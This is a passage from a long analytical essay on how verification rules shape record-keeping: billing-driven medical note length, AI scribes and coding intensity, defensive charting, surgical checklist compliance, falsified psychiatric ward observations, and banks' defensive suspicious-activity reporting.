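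It is harder to say how much of this the billing rules caused. Rule and colleagues found that notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28 percent longer than notes for level 3, after adjusting for factors such as the year and the author's experience. The rules would produce that pattern, but so would sicker patients, who need longer notes. The rules alone also can't explain the growth, because the same counts applied throughout the decade. The study's estimates imply that someone who joined in 2018 would write notes 26 percent longer than a similar colleague who joined in 2005. A plausible guess is that the rules rewarded length all along, while software and training made longer notes easier to write. The study did not measure whether patients fared better or worse.

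*Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of doctors' motives. Over six months from September 2024, a surgical care provider and a sociologist spent about 100 hours watching an emergency surgery team at a teaching hospital and interviewed 15 of its members. "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" one surgeon told them. Another had built the team's templates to try to meet every financial and legal requirement, and found it odd that a skin examination counted only if the note listed skin as a separate system.

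This made the notes harder to use. One resident wrote that a patient's feeding tube was out, in a note that still contained copied text listing it as in place. A surgeon who never staples skin found a note that described a wound as "closed with staples", and had no time to correct it. On rounds, another surgeon scrolled to the end of a long list of tests and examinations from intensive care without finding a conclusion or a plan. A nurse practitioner did not expect anyone to read a whole note, and so cared more about presenting patients well aloud.

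Some of the extra text met requirements that may not have existed. One surgeon had to record the depth of every removal of dead tissue because the hospital's billing coders insisted on it, though the surgeon was fairly sure no rule required it. Lee and colleagues also found clinicians who wrongly believed they had to organize certain notes by organ system. People who aren't sure what a verifier wants tend to write more than the rule requires, so a vague rule can produce more padding than a strict one. The study covered only one hospital, and the researchers asked the surgeons directly about the causes of bloated notes, but they found the copying errors through observation as well as interviews.

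### How long the record takes

Estimates of the time clinicians spend on records range from minutes to hours, largely because researchers measure different things. *A Preliminary Conceptual Framework of Clinical Documentation Burden* (Doherty, Kazley and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found 36 minutes of work in the electronic record for every 30-minute visit. In the paper's own survey, 61 clinicians, mostly nurse practitioners and other advanced practice nurses, estimated that they spent 3.1 hours of each shift writing notes. The surgeons' team estimated that it spent three to four hours of a 12-hour shift in the record, including time spent reading.

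Automatic logs don't depend on memory, but they can give very different results. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) used keyboard and mouse activity and found that family doctors spent 5.7 minutes per visit on notes. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) measured the time from the first keystroke in a note until the doctor saved it, pausing after a minute of inactivity, and found that primary care doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) took about 31 minutes per visit. Because the results differ so much, the change in one measure over time is more informative than its level.

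Nurses mostly record their work in flowsheets, which are grids with a column for each time and a row for each observation. Jacques, Will and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*, cite earlier findings of 631 to 875 entries per 12-hour shift, or about one a minute. At their own hospitals in the northeastern United States, nurses spent 31 percent of a shift (3.7 hours) in flowsheets, according to the software vendor's logs of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. In group discussions with 20 nurses, eight complained of entering the same finding in several places. A few said some entries were more for "covering" oneself than for the patient.

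### Dropping the count in 2021

On January 1, 2021, Medicare stopped using counts of history and examination items to price office visits. Doctors could instead choose a billing level by the time they spent that day or by the difficulty of their decisions. If the counts had been keeping notes long, notes should have become shorter after the change.

Clinicians changed their billing immediately, but their notes stayed much the same. *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy, Hare and colleagues, 2022) followed 303,547 clinicians from September 2020 to April 2021. The share of visits billed at the highest level rose by 1.85 percentage points to 10.1 percent, a 23 percent relative increase. Dermatologists raised the share of their visits billed at level 4 from 22 to 34 percent, according to Apathy's post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute.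 The study found no meaningful change in the length of notes or the time spent on records.

Four months may be too short for habits to change, but longer studies found little more change. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) used data from the record vendor Epic on 166,318 clinicians. Between May 2020 and April 2023, the average note grew by 8 percent, although the time spent writing it fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes. Maisel and colleagues (2023) studied 18,392 doctors who used another vendor's system. A year after the change, the doctors spent 7 to 16 seconds less per visit on notes, depending on specialty, but that time had already been falling before the change.

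Medicare had forecast a saving of only 19 seconds per visit, which may help explain why the effect was small. Inserting a template takes almost no time, so being allowed to leave it out saves almost none. Ending the count also removed a reason to add text but gave doctors no reason to delete it, since they earned nothing by rewriting a template. By contrast, they could earn more immediately by choosing a higher code.

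Templates can remain in use after the rule that produced them has changed. The same change reached emergency departments in January 2023, according to *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, and Medicare had planned it for hospital inpatients on the same date. Yet more than a year later, the surgeon who built the templates in Lee and colleagues' study still explained them by the number of systems a note had to cover. But about 40 percent of the clinicians in the Epic data did reduce their average note length. Organizations whose notes became shorter had also cut back on copying and on tools that pull in text from elsewhere in the chart.

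Researchers disagree about how much billing rules ever contributed to the length of American notes. *Practice Efficiency in Dermatology* cites a study that found American notes three to five times as long as those in other countries and named billing requirements as a root cause. *Neonatal informatics* attributes a sizeable part of the difference to culture, because doctors use the daily note to hand patients over to colleagues. The 2021 change can't settle the question, because a habit the rules created could outlast them. The change also applied to everyone at once, which left no comparison group, and it came during a pandemic. In April 2021, doctors also had to start giving patients immediate access to their notes, which may have changed how doctors wrote them.

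Some evidence suggests that the reform improved doctors' notes without changing how long they spent writing them. In Maisel and colleagues' 2025 study, 84 percent of primary care doctors said they now put less time and effort into reviewing body systems. About a quarter said they put more into the assessment and plan, the part that explains what the doctor thinks and intends to do. On a ten-point scale from writing for billing to writing for patient care, the average rose from 5.7 to 6.3. Logged time fell only slightly, from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes per visit, and doctors who felt the most relief hadn't saved more time than the others.

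If those answers are accurate, they show displacement in reverse, with effort moving from the part of the note that reviewers used to count to the part that colleagues need. But they are doctors' opinions of their own notes, at a medical center that had trained them extensively on the new rules. The American Medical Association, which had written the new guidance, also paid for the study and had employed three of its authors.

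### AI scribes and the price of a visit

AI scribes, which work from a recording of the visit, make text even easier to produce and save clinicians some time. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. The users spent 13 fewer minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw about one extra patient every two weeks, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review from October 2026. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency doctors spent 73 seconds (28 percent) less per patient on notes when they used a scribe.

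Note-writing time has been falling even without scribes, so comparison groups matter. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports on a group of 3,442 doctors in which time per visit fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users, so the scribe saved about 12 seconds. Doctors may benefit more than these time savings indicate. In a randomized trial described in the October review, two competing scribes both improved doctors' well-being scores, and one also made the work feel less demanding. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) found that the vast majority of users felt they were saving time, but that the doctors who had been slowest before actually saved the most. Some of those doctors would probably have sped up without a scribe, since unusually high figures tend to fall back toward the average.

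Scribes also raise bills. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 UCSF doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, before and after adoption. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' work. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year for each doctor. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, an increase UCSF puts at 2.8 percent. Those figures imply about 29 visits a week, so higher billing per visit would explain roughly 60 percent of the weekly increase in units and extra patients the rest, though the margin of error is wide.

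Insurers didn't reject more claims from the doctors who adopted a scribe, so the notes satisfied the verifier. That doesn't show whether the doctors did more for each patient. Holmgren and colleagues say they can't separate additional services or more accurate coding from upcoding (billing for more than the visit justified). The doctors had also chosen for themselves whether to use a scribe.

Higher billing codes can have an innocent explanation. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy doctors often leave out longstanding conditions and understate how hard a decision was. A scribe that catches these omissions makes the bill more accurate. At Texas Oncology, for example, the number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* also gives fuller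 documentation as the likely reason six health systems with scribes moved to higher codes between 2018 and 2024. But the 2021 rule change fell in the middle of that period and raised codes across the country independently of AI.

The largest estimates come from insurers. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that a Blue Cross Blue Shield study put the added cost of AI-assisted hospital coding at $942 million through 2025. The study found that hospitals recorded many more patients as having complex conditions, but it found no evidence that their treatment had changed, according to *研究：美国医院用AI写病历，保险公司两年多掏9.42亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The companies that make the tools blame the billing system, as LaPointe reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). *AI scribes, billing tools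 drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) covers a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per clinician, about four times the UCSF figure.

Both sides may be right, because a bill can be more accurate even when the patient gets no more care. Unless the fuller record leads to better treatment, patients pay higher premiums for the same visit.

Insurers have started to respond with a new penalty. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began cutting many claims at levels 4 and 5 by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. Unclear records now lose practices money again, just as software has made it possible to produce a full-looking record with little effort. Practices with a good scribe can respond by adding text. The cost will fall more heavily on small practices and clinics for poor patients, which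 Dai and colleagues expect to adopt the tools later.

### What detailed records are good for

If insurers required no record, a dishonest doctor could bill for the most expensive examination every time, so some rule against billing for unrecorded work is hard to avoid. The 1995 and 1997 rules were weak because they counted items that doctors could easily record without doing the work.

Detailed records also help the next person who treats the patient. Corby, Ash and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and students for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025). One called carrying notes forward "the backbone" of hospital charting because it keeps a changing team informed. Copying a radiology report word for word also avoids retyping and dictation mistakes, but all 22 said that copying can spread errors. The nurses in Jacques and colleagues' groups complained about duplicate entries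 but valued being able to check when someone last changed a dressing and what the wound had looked like.

Researchers use the same records to follow how diseases such as multiple sclerosis progress across many patients. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues argue that concise, informative notes serve this purpose better than thin or bloated ones. Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which a standard template and training led residents to write shorter, timelier and higher-quality notes.

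AI scribes could also make fraud easier to detect. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the note the doctor signed. The recording would give reviewers evidence other than the doctor's own account. It can show whether anyone asked the questions whose answers appear in the note, though it can't prove that the doctor felt the patient's abdomen.

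## Defensive charting and checklists in hospitals

Under the maxim "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done", clinicians face penalties for unclear verification in law as well as in billing. They chart defensively because, when a patient comes to harm, a court or complaints panel may conclude from a gap in the record that an examination never happened, and the consequences for the doctor can be far worse than losing part of a fee.

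*Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes a New York patient who came to an emergency department with a headache and died there from an undiagnosed brain hemorrhage. The resident on duty said a neurologist had advised against further tests. The neurologist did not remember the conversation, and nobody had recorded it. The jury decided one of the two doctors was being dishonest and awarded the family $44 million. A one-line note in the chart giving the neurologist's name, the time and the advice would probably have protected the resident.

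In that case, the missing note was one piece of evidence among others. China made the penalty explicit in 2002, when its Supreme People's Court reversed the burden of proof in medical injury cases, so that an unclear case counted against the hospital. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* links the change to a shift toward defensive medicine at some institutions, but the link is hard to prove because so much else was changing in Chinese hospitals.

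### What clinicians say they do

*Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviews 17 qualitative studies of how clinicians respond to the fear of lawsuits, complaints and professional discipline. Ten of the studies covered childbirth. Seven of the 17 came from the UK and only one from the United States, the source of most statistical research on defensive medicine.

In surveys, often 80 to 90 percent of clinicians say they practice defensively. But apart from caesarean sections, they named few specific treatments they gave for defensive reasons. The change they mentioned most was more documentation. A midwife in New Zealand described writing "screeds and screeds to cover yourself". Danish family doctors singled out notes that list one normal finding after another. American notes have the same lists, partly because of billing rules. Those rules don't apply in Denmark,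 so they can't be the only cause.

The clinicians said this writing took time away from patients, especially from emotional support, which is hard to show on a chart. "We spend more time with administrative things than really taking care of patients," said one obstetrician in Switzerland. Clinicians in several studies also avoided patients with complex needs, and Australian midwives described moving from deliveries to research, administration or care before and after birth. A few people saw benefits, because worrying about complaints had led them to explain more to patients and take more care over consent.

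Interviews are good evidence of why clinicians think they write what they do, but they can't show how long the extra writing takes or whether patients fare worse as a result. People with strong feelings about lawsuits may also be more willing to join a study about them. Lorenc and colleagues included no studies of patients, who might value some of the records that clinicians find excessive.

The interviews also don't show how much of the charting is due to the law and how much to other pressures. Few participants described being sued themselves, and the Danish doctors blamed much of their paperwork on a government scheme for appraising quality. Some of what clinicians call defensive charting might therefore continue even if nobody could sue them.

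Software logs give similar evidence. In 2019, across 351 American outpatient health systems, clinicians in the states with the highest malpractice payouts spent about as long on records as clinicians in other states. The only difference was in the specialties at highest risk of claims, and it was about three minutes of note-writing a day. But this comparison would not detect a fear that clinicians feel equally everywhere, and the fear in the interviews had little to do with the actual risk of a lawsuit.

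### Which records protect a doctor

The clinicians are right that gaps in the chart are dangerous. Ghaith and colleagues cite earlier research in which documentation problems played a part in 10 to 20 percent of American malpractice suits, and 70 percent of those involved missing entries. In one of their cases, a doctor suspected a blood clot in a patient's lung and told her to go to the emergency department, but did not write down the advice. The patient went home and died. The doctor had no evidence of the advice and settled for $2 million.

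In *Medico-legal issues related to emergency physicians' documentation in Canadian emergency departments*, Smith, Lemay and colleagues (2023) studied 1,628 lawsuits and complaints from the files of the association that defends Canadian doctors. Expert reviewers had criticized an emergency doctor's records in 391 of them, or 24 percent. The researchers read a random fifth of the 391 in detail. Most criticisms concerned the first assessment, where the experts wanted to see important symptoms, examination findings, other diagnoses the doctor had considered, and the reasons for ruling them out. In a typical example, the doctor had not explained why a patient with back trouble didn't need a scan for a compressed nerve.

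A colleague taking over that patient would want the same explanation, so records that satisfy this verifier can be useful beyond verification, unlike a list of normal findings.

Records written for show gave doctors little protection in the American cases. One patient with a severe headache signed a form accepting the risks of leaving an emergency department early, and died days later from a burst aneurysm. The court still issued a $9 million verdict, because the form didn't show that the doctor had explained the danger or tried hard to persuade him to stay. Templates can also do harm if they put a phrase like "moves all 4 extremities" in the record of a patient with an amputation, because a lawyer can use the error to argue that the doctor was careless about everything else.

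Courts can also compare records, which a billing reviewer with a single note can't do. After a car crash, a doctor recorded a normal neck examination, but the triage nurse had recorded neck pain as the patient's main complaint. The patient had a broken neck, and the nurse's note was decisive in a $9 million verdict. In another case, a doctor added details to a chart after the patient died, including a calf examination. The additions may have been true, but the software had stored the time of each one, and the doctor settled for $3 million.

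CRICO (2026), the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, also discourages padding. In an April newsletter, it warns that defensive documentation makes notes longer without making them clearer. Because CRICO pays when cases are lost, it would have good reason to recommend longer notes if they helped defend against claims.

Neither review can show how much protection a good record gives. Ghaith and colleagues chose cases to illustrate mistakes, and lawyers often decide whether to sue after reading the chart, so a form that discouraged a lawsuit would never appear in a database of court cases. Smith and colleagues had no comparison group of patients who didn't complain. They cite another study in which 32 percent of emergency charts had missing or inadequate discharge advice, so some of these gaps may be common in ordinary charts. Experts reading a chart after a disaster also know which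 missing detail mattered.

### Patients who can't sue

To measure the effect of the threat of a lawsuit, researchers need to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who can't. The economists Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine*, found patients who can't sue in the US military. Active-duty service members can't sue over treatment by active-duty doctors on a base, but their families, military retirees, and service members treated at civilian hospitals can.

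Base hospitals differ from civilian ones in ways other than immunity, so Frakes and Gruber didn't only compare service members' care on and off base. They also measured the gap between base and civilian care for families and retirees, who can sue in both places. If the gap is larger for service members, immunity is a likely reason. As a second test, they studied closures of base hospitals, which moved service members into civilian care, where they could sue. After a closure, service members were treated about 3 to 4 percent more intensively, relative to other military patients in the area.

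NBER's research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that service members who couldn't sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care overall and 22 percent less diagnostic testing. There was no evidence from deaths or readmissions that they did worse, although the researchers don't consider this conclusive. The effect might differ elsewhere, because service members are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary.

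The study measured treatment and its results, including days in bed, procedures, tests, deaths and safety incidents, but not the length or content of the notes. The strongest causal evidence on liability therefore doesn't cover changes in note-writing, which clinicians mention most. The study also left childbirth out of its analysis of testing, because the billing codes for a delivery already include monitoring of the baby's heartbeat. Midwives and obstetricians gave that monitoring as their most detailed example of a defensive test.

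The result still matters here because a test also creates a record. A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen and finds nothing can only write that down, but a scan leaves an image that another expert can check years later. Extra scans with no measurable benefit to patients look like effort displaced toward work that a court can verify.

In a review of research on malpractice reform, Courtemanche concludes that capping awards for harms such as pain and suffering reduces the use of medical services other than diagnostic tests, without hurting patients. This may be because a cap makes losing a lawsuit cheaper without making lawsuits much less likely, so doctors who order scans to avoid being sued at all still have a reason to order them.

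### What Ontario's checklists recorded

Unlike a note, which describes work a clinician says is already done, a checklist is supposed to change the work itself. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, and the operating team stops to go through them before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the surgeons leave the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the planned operation.

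In July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report how often they used a surgical checklist, and published each hospital's figure. An operation without a recorded checklist lowered the figure even if the team had prepared well. Someone at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether a checklist counted as complete. Reported compliance across the province was 92 percent in the months before the rule took effect and never fell below 98 percent afterward.

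*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed during three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Fewer patients had an unplanned second operation, but more had blood clots in deep veins. A study that tests this many outcomes will usually find a few differences by chance.

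The checklist may still have had a modest benefit, since the margin of error runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. But the study rules out anything like the halving of deaths that had persuaded hospitals around the world to adopt the checklist.

The public health expert Lucian Leape gave one explanation in an editorial published with the study. He doubted that hospitals were using the checklist as often as they said, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

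### What observers saw in the operating room

Studies that watch surgical teams support this doubt. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* reviewed video of 45 gynecological operations in one operating room. The teams always carried out the checklist's first two stages in some form, and the last stage in 80 percent of operations. But they completed only 47 percent of the individual items, while the patients' records showed 89 percent as completed.

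Other hospitals show similar gaps. Colorado hospitals had described checklists as standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) used 854 direct observations from ten of these hospitals and found that actual use fell short of that description and varied between surgical specialties. A project report published by AHRQ (2024), the US agency for research on healthcare quality, found that teams performed at least 80 percent of checklist items in only about half of operations.

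The size of the gap depends on what the verifier counts. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, 93 percent of patients' charts contained the checklist form, but staff had ticked every box on only 22 percent of the forms. A ministry that counted forms would have rated the hospital excellent. Managers can use the blank boxes to see which steps teams skip, but if a rule penalized blanks, staff could easily tick those boxes instead.

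*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* describes how a reported compliance figure can fail to reflect the actual safety check. The researchers observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital and interviewed the nurses who did the charting. The hospital based its reports on a separate compliance form, not on the checklist itself. The nurse therefore had to document a conversation that also depended on the surgeon and the anesthetist.

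### Why checklists worked elsewhere

Supporters of the checklist can cite studies with much better results. In the original WHO study, published in 2009, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent. Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist* reports that the study covered eight hospitals in rich, middle-income and poor countries and that teamwork also improved. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of three before-and-after studies that found 43 percent fewer deaths.

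Supporters of checklists respond to the Ontario study by arguing that Ontario introduced a form, while the successful hospitals changed how surgical teams worked. Apart from the WHO study, the projects with large effects either trained teams extensively or used a much broader set of checklists, covering care from before the operation until the patient went home. Ontario didn't require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational program or something similar. If training explains the different results, the intensity of the training must have mattered, not just whether hospitals offered it.

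The most striking evidence for doing the checklist properly comes from a Dutch hospital. After the hospital made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it in 39 percent of operations. For those patients, the odds of death were 77 percent lower than before the checklist, according to figures that Urbach and colleagues quote. The odds didn't fall when staff completed only part of it.

Most of that difference probably comes from how sick the patients were. When staff didn't complete any of the checklist, the odds of death were 57 percent higher than before it was introduced. Skipping a checklist can't make an operation more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed, so those patients must have been sicker on average. A team treating someone who is bleeding to death has little time for a form. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*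 quotes a smaller reduction from the Dutch study, 56 percent, which is still large.

Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was about half that of the WHO hospitals, and 61 percent of their operations were outpatient procedures. Staff in the WHO study knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful in general. If so, some of the benefit came from close observation, and a self-reported percentage can't replace that observation.

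The AHRQ project provides some evidence that pausing matters more than filling in the form. Where teams always stopped at the three critical points, staff were more likely to say that the checklist had helped avert complications. Teams also used the checklist better when surgeons believed in it. These correlations may only show that good teams do everything better, but they suggest that a hospital should check whether people stop and talk.

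### Ward checks that nobody made

Mental health wards have a simpler check than the surgical one. A staff member looks at a patient at set intervals, makes sure the patient is safe, and signs a sheet. When a patient dies, an English coroner may hold an inquest and compare the sheet with witness accounts and camera footage. If the evidence reveals a risk of more deaths, the coroner must send a report to whoever can act on it.

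*Mahamoud Ali* (Naqshbandi, 2024), a coroner's report, concerns a 40-year-old man who entered a psychiatric ward in east London in August 2020 after two falls in the street. Staff were supposed to check on him every 15 minutes. At about 5:40 p.m. the next day, a nurse saw that the entries for 5:00, 5:15 and 5:30 were blank and filled them in, recording that Ali was asleep. At about 6:00 p.m., staff found him unresponsive on the floor with a brain injury, and he died five days later. The jury concluded that his death was an accident.

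By filling in the blank entries, the nurse turned an unclear verdict into a false good one. This would have taken only seconds, and without the inquest the sheet would have looked like evidence of careful work. The hospital trust told the coroner of 11 later deaths in which staff may also have recorded checks that they hadn't made. Most of those deaths came before a project to improve observations that began in September 2022. But in October 2023, the trust wrote to staff that falsification had increased despite the project. Some of the increase may reflect managers looking harder for false entries.

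Stricter rules about blanks can backfire by encouraging false entries. Suppose a worker has already missed a check. Leaving the entry blank brings a penalty of p, and a false entry brings a penalty of F if someone catches it, which happens with probability q. Lying carries the smaller expected penalty whenever qF is less than p. If F is 100 and managers catch one false entry in 50, the expected penalty for lying is 2, so any larger penalty for a blank gives the worker a reason to lie. A larger penalty for blanks also gives workers a stronger reason to make the check in the first place, but that doesn't help when they are unable to make it.

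Sometimes staff can't do the checks they have to record. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Anna Elliott* describes a support worker who was responsible for 15-minute checks but left the ward to answer two emergency calls elsewhere. The worker's colleagues didn't know, and staff missed the checks on Elliott for most of two hours, but the sheet recorded them as done. The jury found that the whole unit had too few staff that night. An accurate sheet would have shown managers the shortage.

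Managers may also take part in falsifying records. BBC News' *Health workers falsified checks of man found dead* reports on the inquest into the death of Henok Zaid Gebrsslasie, a 23-year-old patient in Coventry whom staff left unobserved for three hours. One worker admitted to a "habit" of rewriting observation notes, and another said a more senior colleague had told him to falsify them.

A check can lose its value even when the record of it is true. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *2025-0507* (2025), a coroner's report on two other wards in east London, found that staff often didn't use observations to engage with patients, which is part of their purpose. A worker who only glances through a door can truthfully sign the sheet, but the visit is much less useful. The coroner also heard of inaccurate or possibly falsified checks, years after similar concerns first arose and despite a series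 of action plans.

The clearest example of a record made for show involves a patient who died of natural causes. Hassell (2026), in *Najib Naagi*, describes a London patient whom staff had to check every hour, on the half hour. A support worker recorded checks at 4:30, 5:30 and 6:30 a.m., but the ward's cameras showed the worker looking in at 4:48 and 6:18, an hour and a half apart. The trust's lawyer pointed out that the worker had looked in again at 6:36, so the number of checks was right. Hassell rejected the argument. Hourly checks are meant to limit how long a patient can be in trouble before anyone notices, and three checks at the wrong times don't do that.

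The trust later apologized and admitted that the recorded times were wrong, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS Trust admits inaccurate patient records after coroner's criticism*. Hassell recommended that staff make checks on time and, when they miss one, say so in the record at the time. This can work only if admitting a missed check brings a lighter penalty than lying does on average. Hospitals can reduce the penalty for admitting a missed check by treating it as a possible sign of short staffing. They can raise the average penalty for lying by comparing a random sample of sheets with camera footage, without waiting for a death.

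## Banks that report too many suspicious transactions

Almost every country requires banks to tell the authorities when a transaction looks like money laundering (moving the proceeds of crime so that they appear legitimate). The government is the principal and the bank is the agent. Unlike a nurse's chart, which only describes the work, a bank's report is part of the work itself, because investigators use it to decide whom to look at. A bank that files too many reports can therefore make all of them less useful.

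### The duty to report

American banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000. Launderers can avoid this by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones, so in 1996 the government added a second form, the suspicious activity report. A bank must file one when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. The government left "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't plan around it. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury, which forwards them to law enforcement agencies. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, cites FinCEN's estimate that each report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours.

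In 2004, Riggs Bank had to pay $25 million for failing to report suspicious transactions, and AmSouth Bank had to pay $50 million. But nobody fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer, and US law protects the bank if that customer sues. Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, was one of the innocent customers reported.

This amounts to a penalty for unclear verification, because a bank can rarely prove afterward that it had good reasons for not reporting. A clerk may have found a customer's explanation convincing, but nobody can recreate that conversation years later, when a court convicts the customer. By then, it is hard to tell whether the clerk judged the case carefully and got it wrong or never considered it. Filing a report protects the bank whether or not the customer turns out to be guilty.

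### How a large fine makes a bank cry wolf

In Takáts's model, the bank first decides whether to monitor its transactions. Monitoring costs money but gives the bank a high or low signal of how suspicious each transaction is. Without monitoring, the bank can't report anything, because the form asks for details. The bank then sets a threshold, reporting either all transactions or only those with a high signal. The government sees which transactions the bank reported, but not the signals. It decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions, and fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report.

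Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. Then 90 of the 100 laundering transactions look suspicious, but so do 90 of the 900 honest ones. A bank that reports only what looks suspicious files 180 reports, and half of them are correct. Among the 820 transactions it doesn't report, 10 are laundering.

The government investigates hardest where laundering is most likely. If it discovers the truth about 82 percent of the reported transactions and 2 percent of the others, it prosecutes 74 of the 100 launderers.

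Now suppose a report costs the bank $100. A transaction that looks innocent has a 1 in 82 chance of being laundering, and the government has a 1 in 50 chance of discovering laundering that the bank didn't report. On average, the bank is fined for 1 in 4,100 of the innocent-looking transactions it doesn't report. If the fine is more than $410,000, which is 4,100 times the cost of a report, it is cheaper to report even these transactions, so the bank reports everything.

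The fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, a bank that monitors and reports properly spends an average of $28 per transaction on monitoring and reports combined. Doing so is worthwhile for the bank only if the fine is at least about $15,600.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transactions | Share of reports that are laundering | Launderers prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
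| Under about $1,900 | Doesn't monitor | 0 | n/a | 16 of 100 |
| $15,600 to $410,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 180 | 50% | 74 of 100 |
| Over $410,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 16 of 100 |

When the bank reports everything, a reported transaction is no more likely to be laundering than any other. The reports don't help the government decide where to look, so it prosecutes 16 launderers, the same number as with no reports. But the largest fines are worse than none, because the bank has also spent $110 per transaction on monitoring and paperwork. For fines between $1,900 and $15,600, the model has no stable outcome. If the bank doesn't monitor, the government investigates more, which makes monitoring worthwhile. Once the bank monitors, the government investigates unreported transactions less, and monitoring stops being worthwhile.

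The upper limit on the fine depends on how hard the government investigates unreported transactions. If its chance of discovering the truth about them doubled to 4 percent, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached $205,000. Takáts therefore argues that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will be investigating harder. The US instead raised fines after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

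Cheap reports are also a problem. The night nurse's hospital gained when a record took less time to write, but one nurse's note didn't make other notes harder to use. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $1, the bank would report everything at any fine above $4,100. Careful monitoring would become worthwhile only at a fine of about $5,700, so no fine could produce selective reports.

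Takáts's most unusual remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. A fee of $99 would undo the effect of the software. It would also make a bank pay for how much each extra report reduces the usefulness of the others. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so the industry would lose nothing. In a version of the model where suspicion is a matter of degree, a fee is generally necessary, because a single fine can't create the right incentives for both monitoring and reporting (the multitask problem). He also suggests lower fines, and a period free of fines for banks that have reported well.

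Reports probably lose their value more slowly than the model predicts. In the model, a report contains no information beyond the fact that the bank filed it. Real reports also describe what happened, and an investigator who can search those descriptions by name loses less when useless reports pile up. Banks are also far from reporting everything. *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, cites a 2018 survey by an industry group, which found that banks reported only about 4 percent of the alerts from their monitoring software.

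### Evidence from the United States

Takáts compares his predictions with American figures up to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. In 2005, FinCEN worried that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

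The pattern fits the model, but a few years of national totals can't show that useless reports caused the fall in prosecutions. After 2001 many investigators may have switched to terrorism cases, where a report can be valuable without leading to a laundering prosecution. FinCEN's complaint is better evidence of defensive filing, because FinCEN receives the reports and had no obvious reason to disparage them.

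The number of reports kept growing, from about 840,000 in 2014 to more than 1.1 million in 2019, according to the FinCEN data that Gao and colleagues cite. These figures don't measure how many of the reports anyone used.

### Reports and convictions across the European Union

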